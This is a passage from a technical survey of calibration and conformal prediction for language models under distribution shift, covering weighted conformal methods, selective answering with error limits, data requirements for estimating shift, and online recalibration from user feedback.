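1. Estimate a density ratio w_i for each labelled source question with a domain classifier trained on embeddings.
2. Give each source score a mass proportional to w_i, and place a mass proportional to λ at infinity.
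3. Compute the weighted conformal threshold from these masses, and use it for the whole target batch.

Ordinary weighted conformal prediction uses the new question's own weight for the mass at infinity, which can be so large that the prediction set contains every option. The method avoids this by setting λ to the largest w_i among the source questions. If all the weights are equal, the method becomes ordinary split conformal prediction.

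The guarantee has the same form as that of Barber and colleagues but allows weights computed from the questions. If λ is at least as large as every w_i, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i E[π_i · d_i].

Here π_i is the share of mass on source score i, and d_i again measures how much swapping example i with the new one changes the distribution of the scores, now conditional on the weights. If no two scores are equal, coverage is also less than 1 − α plus the same sum plus the expected share of mass at infinity.

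A developer cannot calculate the d_i without target labels, so Lin and colleagues add assumptions that relate the d_i to the embeddings. If the embedding determines the distribution of the score, and this distribution changes smoothly with the embedding, the loss of coverage is at most proportional to the weighted average distance between source and target embeddings. This bound is not zero even when source and target are identical, because two questions from one subject still have different embeddings. It helps explain what keeps the loss small but is too loose to give a numerical guarantee.

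Lin and colleagues calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another, using 17 subjects with six options per question. They ran all 272 ordered pairs for 16 open models, with a target coverage of 90%. With ordinary thresholds, every model had pairs with coverage far below 90%, and for several models the median was also below 90%. The new method raised the median for every model and shrank the lower tail. It also produced larger prediction sets, though Lin and colleagues describe the increase as modest. Results were similar with three embedding models, three kinds of domain classifier and a different nonconformity score.

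The lower tail of coverage across domain pairs is better evidence of transfer than the median. If the history threshold is too low for chemistry, the chemistry threshold is higher than necessary for history. Coverage is then too low when transferring from history to chemistry but sufficient in the other direction. As a result, about half of all ordered pairs fall below 90%, and the median is close to 90% for any model. A method can also raise the median by making every set larger.

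### Better weights or larger sets

Each subject pair has one threshold, which determines both coverage and set size, so reweighting cannot improve coverage on a pair without enlarging its sets. It can help only by raising the threshold on pairs where coverage is too low and leaving it unchanged on the others.

Lin and colleagues argue that their method does this, because coverage rose most on the pairs where it had been lowest and hardly changed where it was already above 90%. But a uniform increase in set size would produce much of the same pattern. If larger sets removed a third of the misses on every pair, coverage would rise from 70% to 80% on one pair but only from 97% to 98% on another.

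The mass at infinity enlarges the sets even if the weights carry no useful information. If its share is m, the threshold is the (1 − α)/(1 − m) quantile of the weighted source scores. In ordinary conformal prediction with about 590 questions, the average per subject here, m is 0.2%. A bound in the paper gives an m between 1% and 9% for an effective sample size of 100, which raises the quantile from 90% to between 91% and 99%.

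To test the effect of the mass at infinity, Lin and colleagues multiplied the default λ by factors from 0 to 5, where a factor of 0 leaves only the reweighting. Coverage and set size both rose with the factor. Factors below 1 could leave coverage too low on pairs with a large shift, while factors above 1 made the sets grow rapidly but added little coverage. Reweighting alone was therefore not reliable, and some of the protection against low coverage came from the mass at infinity.

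This mass can still respond to the shift, since uneven weights reduce the effective sample size and increase m. But Lin and colleagues also expect the method to become more cautious when all source weights are low, which indicates that the source has little in common with the target. With the default λ, this does not happen. A factor common to all the weights cancels, so equal weights of 0.01 give the same threshold as equal weights of 1. The nearly equal weights in Afrin and Shihab's audit would have led to almost no correction.

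A fairer test would raise the ordinary threshold on every pair until the average set size matched that of the weighted method, then compare the lower tails of coverage. The paper doesn't include this comparison or any other method designed for shift, so the evidence shows that coverage improved but not how much of the improvement is due to the weights.

### Reweighted filtering of medical answers

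A variant of MACI applies density ratios to filtered answers. Noh and colleagues created a covariate shift by ranking medical answers with SelfCheck, which scores an answer by its consistency with other sampled answers. They put more easy questions in the calibration set and more hard ones in the test set. They used a small classifier to estimate the density ratios from SelfCheck scores and the lengths of prompts and answers, then resampled the calibration answers by these ratios. The table gives the results for a target of 90%.

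| Risk of false claims | Factuality, MACI | Claims kept | Factuality, reweighted | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 57% | 93% | 35% |
| Medium | 82% | 55% | 94% | 27% |
| High | 88% | 39% | 89% | 38% |

The paper describes the retained share of claims as comparable, but it fell by half in the medium-risk group. In the low-risk group, plain MACI with a higher target of 95% had nearly the same effect as reweighting, reaching 94% factuality and keeping 34% of claims. As with prediction sets, the weights mainly change the cutoff in each group. They are useful if they find the right cutoff without labels from the target domain.

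They did this only partly. The correction overshot the 90% target in two groups. With an 80% target, it raised factuality from 68% to 76% in the low-risk group but lowered it from 77% to 75% in the high-risk group. The test was also favourable, because the classifier could use the same kind of score that had defined the shift.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

A system can give its best answer when its confidence passes a threshold and abstain otherwise, rather than return a set or a shortened answer. The guarantee limits the error rate among the answers given, and the share of questions answered measures usefulness. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 10%, to hold with 95% confidence over the choice of calibration data.

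Their method fits separate thresholds to a hierarchy of groups, such as all questions, each subject, and easy, medium and hard questions within a subject. It tries the most specific threshold first and falls back on broader ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions, a single threshold let Qwen3-4B answer 85% of questions but exceeded the limit in 11% of resamples. The hierarchy stayed within the limit in every resample but let the model answer only 48% of questions.

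Separate thresholds for each difficulty level also helped when the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half. They never exceeded the limit, while the single threshold exceeded it in 47% of resamples. But most of the benefit came from answering less often. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to answer the same share of questions as the hierarchy, about 35% under this shift, each exceeded the limit for the worst group in 1% of resamples.

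When another model's scores defined difficulty, a threshold fitted on easy questions gave an error rate of 23% on hard ones. A threshold fitted on hard questions, with difficulty defined by the model's own score, was so strict that the system answered no easy questions. A threshold fitted on the easy questions would have let it answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

Changing only the prompt can have a similar effect. With a new prompt for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B answered 67% of questions at the old threshold, with an error rate of 20%. Recalibration lowered the error rate to 7% but reduced the share of questions answered to 36%.

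In transfers between benchmarks, the filter often accepted no answers. No threshold met the requirement, with or without reweighting, in the transfer from NQ Open to TriviaQA, two sets of open-ended factual questions. Salem and colleagues infer that such tasks are incompatible for transfer. However, calibration on as many as 500 labelled TriviaQA questions also found no threshold that met it, so the experiment does not show that transfer caused the failure. The models may not have produced a large enough group of answers with an error rate safely below 10%.

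The transfer from MMLU-Pro to ARC has a similar problem. With thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions, but both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, so no useful threshold existed there either. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of ARC questions with an MMLU-Pro threshold, 38% after reweighting, and 70% when calibrated on 500 ARC labels. The paper does not give error rates for these transfers, so it is unclear whether the extra answers from reweighting were safe.

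### Refusing to certify

A system can meet an error limit by answering almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also require the system to answer at least a share β of the target questions. Their method either returns a threshold that meets both requirements with a chosen confidence or returns none. It assumes covariate shift with a bounded density ratio.

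1. Divide the possible inputs into K cells in advance, assume that the density ratio is constant within each cell, and estimate it from part of the data.
2. For each candidate threshold, use labelled source examples to find an upper confidence limit on E_source[w · A · (L − α)]. Here A is 1 if the system answers, and L is 1 if the answer is wrong.
3. Require this limit to be below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the estimated weights.
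4. Use unlabelled target questions to find a lower confidence limit on the share answered, and require it to be at least β.
5. Among the thresholds that pass, return the one with the highest lower limit on the share answered. Refuse if none passes.

The expression in step 2 equals E_target[A · (L − α)] by the weighting identity, and it is negative exactly when the error rate among the answers given is below α. Suppose α = 0.10, a system answers 60% of target questions, and its wrong answers make up 5% of all target questions. The expression is then 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.60 = −0.01, and the error rate among the answers given is 0.05/0.60, or about 8.3%.

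Certification is hardest when β is close to the largest share that the system could answer within the error limit. Let s be the gap between the two. Apart from constants and logarithms, the method needs s to be at least

(1/κ) · √(β/n) + √(β/m) + ρ/κ,

where n is the number of labelled source examples, m the number of unlabelled target questions, ρ the error due to the weights, and κ the amount by which the error rate on borderline questions exceeds α. Halving the gap thus takes about four times as much data of both kinds, as well as weights that are twice as accurate.

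The method certified a threshold in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the true weights, but in only 8 when it estimated them. Liu and colleagues found no violations in either case. Using estimates without a safety margin led to statistically significant violations in 662 settings, and weighted conformal prediction led to them in 40.

The drop from 583 to 8 shows how much requiring a guarantee can reduce this number when the weights are unknown. The assumption about cells is also essential, because Liu and colleagues prove that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no valid method can reliably certify every feasible case, however much data it has.

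In a transfer from SQuAD to NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the method returned no threshold. A later analysis estimated that no threshold could have met both the error limit and the required share of answers in the cases tested. If that estimate is right, more data would not have changed the outcome, and the developer would have had to allow more errors, accept fewer answers or use a better model.

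## How much target data is needed

The amount needed depends on the kind of data, because each kind limits accuracy in a different way. Unlabelled target questions show how the mix of inputs has changed. Labelled source examples that resemble the target determine how precisely a developer can fit a correction for the new mix, and labelled target answers show whether the correction worked. Having plenty of one kind does not make up for a lack of another, so a million unlabelled chemistry questions would not help a developer whose labelled examples are all about history.

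### Unlabelled examples for estimating the shift

Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction keeps its coverage if the developer knows the density ratio w. For an estimated ratio ŵ, Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E_source[|ŵ(X) − w(X)|].

Wrong weights correspond to a slightly wrong target, and the method has exact coverage for that target. If the wrong and correct weights both average 1, half their average absolute difference is the total variation distance between the two targets, so coverage on the two targets cannot differ by more than this distance.

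In the history and chemistry example, the true weights are 0.2 and 1.8. Estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 are each off by 0.3, so the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 15 percentage points. These estimates describe a target with 25% history questions instead of 10%. In the worst case, a threshold with 90% coverage on this estimated mix covers all history questions and 87% of chemistry questions. Its coverage on the true mix is then 88%, so the actual loss is at most 2 points.

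The bound gives a rough estimate of how many unlabelled questions a developer needs. Suppose the ratio depends only on the subject, the developer knows the source mix, and the target has K equally common subjects. With m target questions, the bound allows an average loss of about 0.4 · √((K − 1)/m). Keeping this loss to 5 points requires 64 questions for two subjects and about 3,600 for the 57 subjects of MMLU.

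Continuous features require more data. Splitting each of ten features into just two ranges gives 1,024 cells, which would take about 65,000 questions by the same formula, and the ratio may still vary within a cell. A ratio that changes slowly needs less data because it can be estimated from larger cells. By a standard result in nonparametric statistics, the worst-case error for a function of d features with β bounded derivatives shrinks no faster than m^(−β/(2β + d)). With ten features, halving the error takes about 4,100 times as much data if β = 1, but 16 times as much if β = 5. Halving the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters, such as logistic regression, takes only four times as much data, but the error stops shrinking at some point if the model cannot represent the true ratio.

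A simulation in Pournaderi (2026), *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, compares two kinds of model. Only one of the five input features shifted, logistic regression could represent the true ratio exactly, and the true weights were at most 4.1. The fourth column gives the largest difference in coverage, at any threshold, between the real target and the target implied by the estimated weights.

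| Model for the ratio | Unlabelled examples per domain | Loss allowed by the bound | Largest actual difference | Largest estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 250 | 5.8 points | 0.3 points | 6.2 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points | 6.5 |
| Logistic regression | 4,000 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 4.5 |
| Kernel estimate | 1,000 | 18.9 points | 0.3 points | 36.5 |

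The actual differences are too small to rank the estimates. The kernel estimate was poor, but most of its error involved features unrelated to the nonconformity score, and such errors do not affect coverage. However, because of its large weights, guaranteeing 90% coverage with high confidence would have required aiming 20 points higher, at 110%, which is impossible.

Coverage can be accurate even with many features. In simulations by Lei and Candès with 1,000 observations and 100 features, 95% intervals with estimated weights had almost exactly 95% coverage. But the shift was mild, since the weights depended on one feature and varied by at most a factor of two. They also prove that accurate weights are unnecessary if the intervals already have the right coverage for each input, because coverage is then right for any mix of inputs.

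### Reusing the calibration inputs

Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, a paper from November, calculates the cost of estimating a parametric ratio. In its simplest example, the input is a normally distributed number with a different mean in each domain, and the developer estimates the shift by subtracting one sample mean from the other. For n calibration examples, N_t unlabelled target inputs and N_s separate source inputs, the variance of coverage between samples, multiplied by n, approaches

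σ² + γ² · (n/N_t + n/N_s).

Here σ² is the variance when the true ratio is used, and γ measures how strongly an error in the estimated shift affects coverage. If both unlabelled samples are ten times as large as the calibration set, estimating the shift adds only 0.2γ² to σ².

If the developer uses the calibration inputs themselves as the source sample, the variance becomes

σ² + γ² · (n/N_t − 1).

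With more target inputs than calibration examples, estimated weights can give lower error than the true ratio because they adjust to chance variation in the calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually many inputs like the target's, the estimated shift is smaller, and those inputs get less weight.

For parametric ratios in general, Pournaderi proves that estimation error affects coverage only through its relationship with the score. A developer can measure the total uncertainty by repeatedly resampling all the data and recomputing the weights each time. Resampling only the scores understates the uncertainty when the ratio is estimated from separate data. These results apply to large samples and assume that the model contains the true ratio and that the ratio has finite variance.

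### Labelled source examples that resemble the target

Training-conditional coverage is the coverage a developer gets with one calibration sample. For a 90% target, it falls below 90% for about half of all samples. Its standard deviation is about √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is one percentage point for 1,000 calibration labels and four points for an effective sample size of 61. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, a developer needs to target about 91.5% with 1,000 labels and 95% with an effective sample size of 61.

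Reducing this uncertainty takes more source labels when the weights are concentrated. In the history and chemistry example, 100 source labels give the same precision as 61 target labels, so matching the precision of 1,000 target labels takes about 1,640 source labels. If chemistry made up only 2% of the source, it would take about 40,500.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide because it doesn't account for how the weights relate to the scores. Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same distribution of weights, under which 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 440. The standard deviation of coverage is 1.1 points if the large weights fall on examples with low nonconformity scores, 1.4 if the weights are unrelated to the scores, and 1.6 if the large weights fall on examples with high scores. Moving to a harder domain tends to resemble the last case, because the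 target contains more questions that the model does badly on.

### When the largest weight is too pessimistic

Some bounds divide the number of calibration examples, n, by the largest weight, B. Rejection sampling does leave only n/B examples on average. It keeps an example of weight w with probability w/B, so that the remaining examples follow the target distribution.

For other methods, B can greatly overstate how much data is needed. In the September 2026 paper on sharp bounds, Pournaderi describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source but 1.05% of the target. Its members have a weight of 21, and everyone else has a weight of 0.99. Dividing by 21 would count 2,000 calibration examples as only 95, even though the shift affects only about 1% of the target.

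The paper's better bound comes from a short argument. Suppose the desired coverage is 95%, but the chosen threshold covers less than 95% − γ of the target domain.

1. The threshold must be below a fixed score q, chosen so that 95% − γ of target scores are below it.
2. At least 95% of the calibration weight is therefore below q, although the expected share is only 95% − γ.
3. The probability of such an excess depends mainly on the variance of the weighted examples, and the main part of that variance comes from the weights of inputs whose scores are above q.
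4. Only about 5% of the target has such scores. In the worst case these are the inputs with the largest weights, so what matters is the average weight over that 5%.

In the example, this average is (1.05 × 21 + 3.95 × 0.99)/5 ≈ 5.2. The resulting variance is about a quarter of the value calculated from the largest weight alone.

Pournaderi simulated this shift and required 95% coverage with 95% confidence. With 2,000 calibration examples, the weighted method's intervals were 19% wider than those without the confidence requirement, compared with 37% for rejection sampling. Capping the weights at 1 before rejection sampling reduced the 37% to 12%. The cap removes the correction for the subgroup, which lowers coverage by at most about one percentage point, and the developer compensates by setting the coverage target one point higher. With 20,000 examples, the weighted method was best, with intervals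 5% wider, and capping no longer helped.

The largest weight is a fair guide when much of the target has it, as in the history and chemistry example, where 90% of the target has the largest weight, 1.8. Pournaderi also proves a lower limit on how much coverage varies. For any covariate shift and any rule that chooses a single threshold, once the calibration set is large enough, there is a distribution of scores for which coverage has at least a one-in-four chance of missing its intended level by an amount proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n_eff), where n_eff is the effective sample size. Unlabelled data cannot remove this uncertainty, because it remains even if the developer knows the ratio exactly.

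### Prediction sets without a density ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the whole ratio by fitting a threshold h(x) that varies with the input. They use the pinball loss, which charges 1 − α per unit when the threshold is below the score and α per unit when it is above. If h can be any weighted sum of certain features, minimizing this loss on the source gives

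E_source[g(X) · (1{S ≤ h(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every weighted sum g of the same features, where 1{S ≤ h(X)} is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the density ratio is one of these sums, setting g equal to it gives exact coverage on the target. With one feature per subject, for example, the solution is a separate 90% threshold for each subject, which gives 90% coverage on any mix of subjects.

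With hundreds of features, the fit would need many labels. Joshi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the threshold towards a multiple of the ratio. They can compute it without knowing the ratio, because for any function f,

E_source[(f − w)²] = E_source[f²] − 2 · E_target[f] + a constant.

The two averages that depend on f require only unlabelled inputs from each domain. The method assumes covariate shift, and its exact result also requires that the features can represent the ratio. Finite data adds a further error term. The method did better than existing ones on crime statistics and microscope images. It still learns about the ratio indirectly, because minimizing the penalty alone is a standard way to fit one. It therefore reduces the need for unlabelled data but still requires some.

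### Pseudo-labels and stable measurements

Another approach replaces missing target labels with a classifier's own predictions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove that this gives

coverage ≥ 1 − α − source loss − L · ρ.

The source loss counts wrong predictions fully and narrowly correct ones in part. L limits how fast the classifier's margin between classes can change with the input, and ρ is the average distance inputs move within each class. The result assumes that class frequencies stay the same and that this movement is bounded. With a target of 80%, a source loss of 0.10 and L · ρ = 0.15, the guarantee is only 55%.

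Calibrating with predicted labels gives thresholds that are too low, because the predicted class always has the smallest nonconformity score. The sets then contain at most one class, apart from ties, so their coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues raise the threshold by replacing the prediction with a random class whenever the classifier is uncertain. They use labelled source data to decide what counts as uncertain. The table shows coverage on artificially distorted images for a target of 80%, with the average number of classes per set in brackets.

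| Shift | Source labels | Predicted labels | Partly random labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |

Partly random labels produced coverage close to the target level on CIFAR-10, far below it on MNIST, and above it on CIFAR-100, where the prediction sets were almost three times as large as necessary. A developer without labels from the target domain could not tell which of these had happened.

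A stable measuring process can also replace labels. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) predicts pollution levels from cheap sensors, assuming that the distribution of readings for a given pollution level and weather stays the same. Suppose a reading equals twice the pollution level plus noise with mean zero. If target readings average 2, the average pollution level must be 1. Estimating this average takes more readings when the sensor responds more weakly. If pollution levels and noise both have a variance of 1, a sensor one-tenth as responsive needs about 21 times as many readings for the same precision. On real air-quality data, coverage was well below the intended level in transfers from spring to autumn and from one year to the next.

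### Target labels for checking the result

Unlabelled data cannot confirm any of these assumptions, so checking a correction takes target labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy on n randomly chosen answers differs from the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most

2 · exp(−2nt²).

For t = 0.05 and a probability of 5%, this gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 labels. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires four times as many. The inequality is conservative because it holds for any accuracy. A normal approximation gives about 385 labels if accuracy is near 50% and about 140 if it is near 90%.

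Checking calibration takes many more labels than checking coverage. Estimating calibration within 5 points in each of ten score bands, with 95% confidence that all ten estimates are that accurate, takes about 1,200 labels per band by Hoeffding's inequality, or 12,000 in total. Under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which extends this kind of bound to a whole distribution, 738 labels are enough to estimate coverage within 5 points at every threshold at once.

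A developer can also use target labels to test the assumptions behind importance weighting. If covariate shift holds and the weights are right, the weighted source scores and the labelled target scores should have the same distribution. Pournaderi gives a test based on the largest gap between the two distributions. With 100 target labels and a much larger effective source sample, the test rejects the assumptions only if the observed gap is at least about 14 points. Passing the test does not prove the assumptions, since a change in the answers can leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

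### Checking a map or refitting it

With few target labels, it is usually better to refit the source map than to test whether it still works. Suppose accuracy on the target is 70%, and the source map gives scores that are 10 points too high on average. Shifting the scores to match the accuracy on n target labels leaves a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n) in the average score, which is below 10 points once n exceeds 21. A test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 165 labels to detect the original error with 80% probability. This fits Afrin and Shihab's audit, where 16 target labels gave the best temperature but 1,024 labels per domain were rarely enough to reject a failing map.

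A refitted recalibration map looks better than it is when tested on the labels used to fit it, so a developer who needs evidence that it works has to hold out some target labels for testing. Conformal prediction has an advantage here because setting its threshold on target labels already guarantees coverage on average.

Target labels can also be cheaper than transfer, because fewer are needed for the same precision and they require neither a density ratio nor the assumption of covariate shift. Transfer is worthwhile when source labels are plentiful and target labels are expensive or not yet available.

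The table lists the data each method uses and the assumption that takes the place of missing target labels.

| Method | Labelled data | Unlabelled target data | Assumption in place of target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source map, unchanged | One source | None | Accuracy at each score stays the same |
| Multicalibration | One or more sources, with enough examples of each group | None | Covariate shift that the groups can describe |
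| Map fitted on perturbed data | One source | None | Real errors resemble those from the perturbation |
| Importance weighting | One source that covers the target | Inputs, more for complex ratios | Covariate shift and accurate weights |
| Label-shift correction | One source | Scores, often 1,000 or more | Label shift |
| Map predicted from a few questions | Many domains | About 5 to 20 questions | The questions reveal the model's accuracy |
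| Robust conformal threshold | One source | None | The shift is within a chosen size |
| Regularized quantile regression (Joshi and colleagues) | One source, plus unlabelled source inputs | Inputs | Covariate shift, with a ratio the features can represent |
| Pseudo-labels (Siahkali and colleagues) | One source | Inputs | Same class frequencies, small shift within classes, accurate classifier |
| Stable measurement (Choi) | One source with outcomes, readings and context | Readings and context | Same readings for a given outcome and context |
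| Temperature fitted on the target | From about 16 target labels | None | None about the shift |
| Conformal threshold set on the target | At least 9 target labels for 90% coverage | None | None about the shift |

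## Recalibration from user feedback after deployment

Target labels collected before launch can go out of date as users, subjects and model versions change. If feedback shows whether each answer was right, the system can adjust its threshold or recalibration map immediately. This requires no assumption about the type of shift, but the guarantee covers only the error rate averaged over a long run of questions, not the next question or any particular subject.

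### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level of a conformal set after every outcome. Let α be the error rate the developer wants and α_t the working level in round t, which puts the threshold at the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores. Let err_t be 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

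α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t).

The working level rises after a success, which makes the next set smaller, and falls after a miss, which makes the next set larger. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, a success raises the level by 0.001 and a miss lowers it by 0.009, so the level holds steady only if one set in ten misses.

The long-run bound comes from adding up the updates. After T rounds, the level has moved by γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. It cannot move far, because below 0 the set contains every answer and cannot miss, and above 1 the set is empty and must miss. The level thus stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

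|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

for any sequence of questions and answers. With a starting level of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.91/10 = 0.091 for a step size of 0.01 and 0.95/50 = 0.019 for 0.05. The first allows coverage anywhere from 80.9% to 99.1%, and the second from 88.1% to 91.9%. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, for which the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.181.

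Larger steps tighten the bound but make the sets less stable. At a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035. The sets for the next seven questions then contain every possible answer, however easy or hard the questions are.

Average coverage can be exactly on target even when none of the prediction sets is useful. Suppose a new subject is so hard that the right answer always scores above every calibration score. Any finite threshold then excludes the right answer, and only the set of all answers includes it. The update settles into a cycle of nine full sets, which give no information, followed by one smaller set that leaves out the right answer. Average coverage is then 90%.

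A developer can break this cycle by adding recent target scores to the calibration sample. Gibbs and Candès did this when predicting the volatility of share prices, using the latest 1,250 trading days. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while an adaptive level kept coverage over two-year windows within the range expected by chance. Coverage swung much more widely when they used a score that did not divide each prediction error by the predicted volatility.

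Their second test is closer to a change of domain. They predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, taking counties in order of time zone from east to west. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method kept it near 90%. Barber and colleagues' fixed weights also allow for drift, but they don't use outcomes to correct the coverage.

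A stricter guarantee would keep misses within the allowance after every round, so that good results later could not make up for a bad start. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, calculates how much larger the prediction sets would have to be. At a 10% error rate, each of the first nine sets must contain every possible answer. Under regularity conditions, the smallest possible total increase in set size over T rounds grows as log T if only the total at a final round known in advance matters, and as T^(1/3) if the expected increase has to stay low at every round. The average increase per round therefore shrinks towards zero. These rates hold for independent draws from one distribution, so they don't include any increase needed to adapt to a shift.

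### Online Platt scaling and calibeating

Outcomes can also update a recalibration map. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) builds on the fact that Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one feature, the logit of the score. The method corrects each score with the current slope a and shift b, then adjusts both to reduce log loss once the answer is known to be right or wrong. It makes these adjustments with the online Newton step, which uses the curvature of past losses and does not require refitting the map to all past data.

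The guarantee concerns regret, which is the method's total log loss minus that of the best fixed pair (a, b) chosen in hindsight. If all scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99 and the comparison includes pairs with a² + b² ≤ B², then for B ≥ 1 and T ≥ 10,

regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) · log T + 1.

For B = 2, the average extra loss per answer is at most 0.38 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.006 after 100,000. The 0.38 bound is large, since always forecasting 0.5 gives a log loss of only 0.69.

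Low regret does not guarantee calibration, because the best fixed map may be poor. Suppose answers scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time in the first half of a stream and 50% in the second. The best fixed map assigns them 0.70, which is off by 20 points in each half, yet a method that always output 0.70 would have no regret on these answers.

Calibeating, a technique from Foster and Hart, adds a correction based on the forecaster's record. Tracking, the simpler version, sorts the online Platt forecasts into bins of width 0.1 and replaces each new forecast with the share of past answers in its bin that were right. If answers with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 have been right 85% of the time, the next forecast in that range is changed to 0.85.

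Tracking has no calibration guarantee of its own, because an adversary who sees each forecast can make the answer right whenever the forecast is at most 0.5 and wrong otherwise. A second version, hedging, chooses at random between neighbouring forecasts within each bin. For bins of width ε, its expected calibration error is at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T)

for any sequence of outcomes. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.25 after 10,000 outcomes and 0.10 after 160,000.

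Gupta and Ramdas tested the methods on artificial streams of 6,000 examples, training a classifier on the first 1,000. In one stream, the share of positive labels fell from 95% to 5%, and online Platt scaling adapted well. In another, the inputs drifted until the classifier's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and the method reversed the predictions by learning a negative slope. Earlier in that stream, when the classifier's errors were less regular, Platt scaling could improve the predictions only slightly.

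They also created drift in four real datasets by reordering the rows, for instance by sorting a bank's customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the raw scores, a fixed Platt map and a map refitted at intervals, although the refitted map came close. Tracking did best on all four datasets. None of these tests used a language model, and every example came with its true label.

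### Feedback only on the answers shown

Users of a language model rarely supply the right answer. They may give a thumbs up or down, but this rates only the answer they saw. If the system abstains, it gets no information about whether its answer would have been right.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) introduces ExAUL, a method that uses user feedback to choose when a model should answer. It aims to keep the error rate among the answers given below a limit α while abstaining as little as possible. In each round, ExAUL draws a confidence threshold at random from a grid of 1,000 and answers only if the model's score reaches the threshold. It then assigns a loss to the outcome, and thresholds with high estimated losses become less likely in later draws. For a 10% limit and 30,000 questions, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.994 for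 a wrong one and 0.105 for abstaining, so answering has the lower expected loss when the chance of an error is below about 10.6%.

One thumbs up or down can give the loss for many thresholds at once, which Lee and colleagues call feedback unlocking. Suppose an answer scores 0.7 and the system shows it because the threshold is 0.6. Every threshold up to 0.7 would have shown the same answer, so the feedback gives the loss for all of them. If the threshold were 0.8 instead, the system would abstain and learn only the fixed loss for abstaining, which applies to every threshold above 0.7.

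ExAUL makes up for the missing feedback by dividing each observed loss by roughly the chance of drawing a threshold that would have revealed it. If only 20% of draws would have shown an answer, a thumbs down on it counts about five times. Drawing thresholds at random also lets the system occasionally try lower ones after a run of errors.

With H thresholds, ExAUL's regret over T questions grows at most as √(T · ln H), the same rate as for a system that always receives the right answer as feedback. The bound for the standard algorithm it builds on is larger by a factor of √H, or about 32 for 1,000 thresholds. ExAUL's guarantee is still loose at realistic lengths. With a target error rate of 10%, after 30,000 questions, half of them answered, it ensures only that the actual error rate is below about 24%, with 95% probability.

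In the tests, the error rate depended on the mix of questions. Lee and colleagues combined TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions in streams of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 10%. The table gives the error rate among the answers shown.

| Share from Natural Questions | GPT-5.4, mixed throughout | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed throughout | GPT-5.4, one switch | Llama-3.1-8B, one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
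| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.1% | 12.4% |

Within each stream, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. A user who asked only questions like those in Natural Questions would therefore see an error rate far above the limit, even when the stream as a whole met it.

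All of this feedback came from language models. GPT-5.4-nano compared each answer with a reference answer and agreed with human annotators on 91.69% of about 4,300 responses. If every disagreement was a wrong answer marked as right, and disagreements were as common among the answers shown as in that sample, a reported error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 18%. In another test, a language model played the user and asked follow-up questions. After 15,000 questions, ExAUL's error rate was about 11%, compared with 19% when the system answered every question.

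### Missing and corrupted feedback

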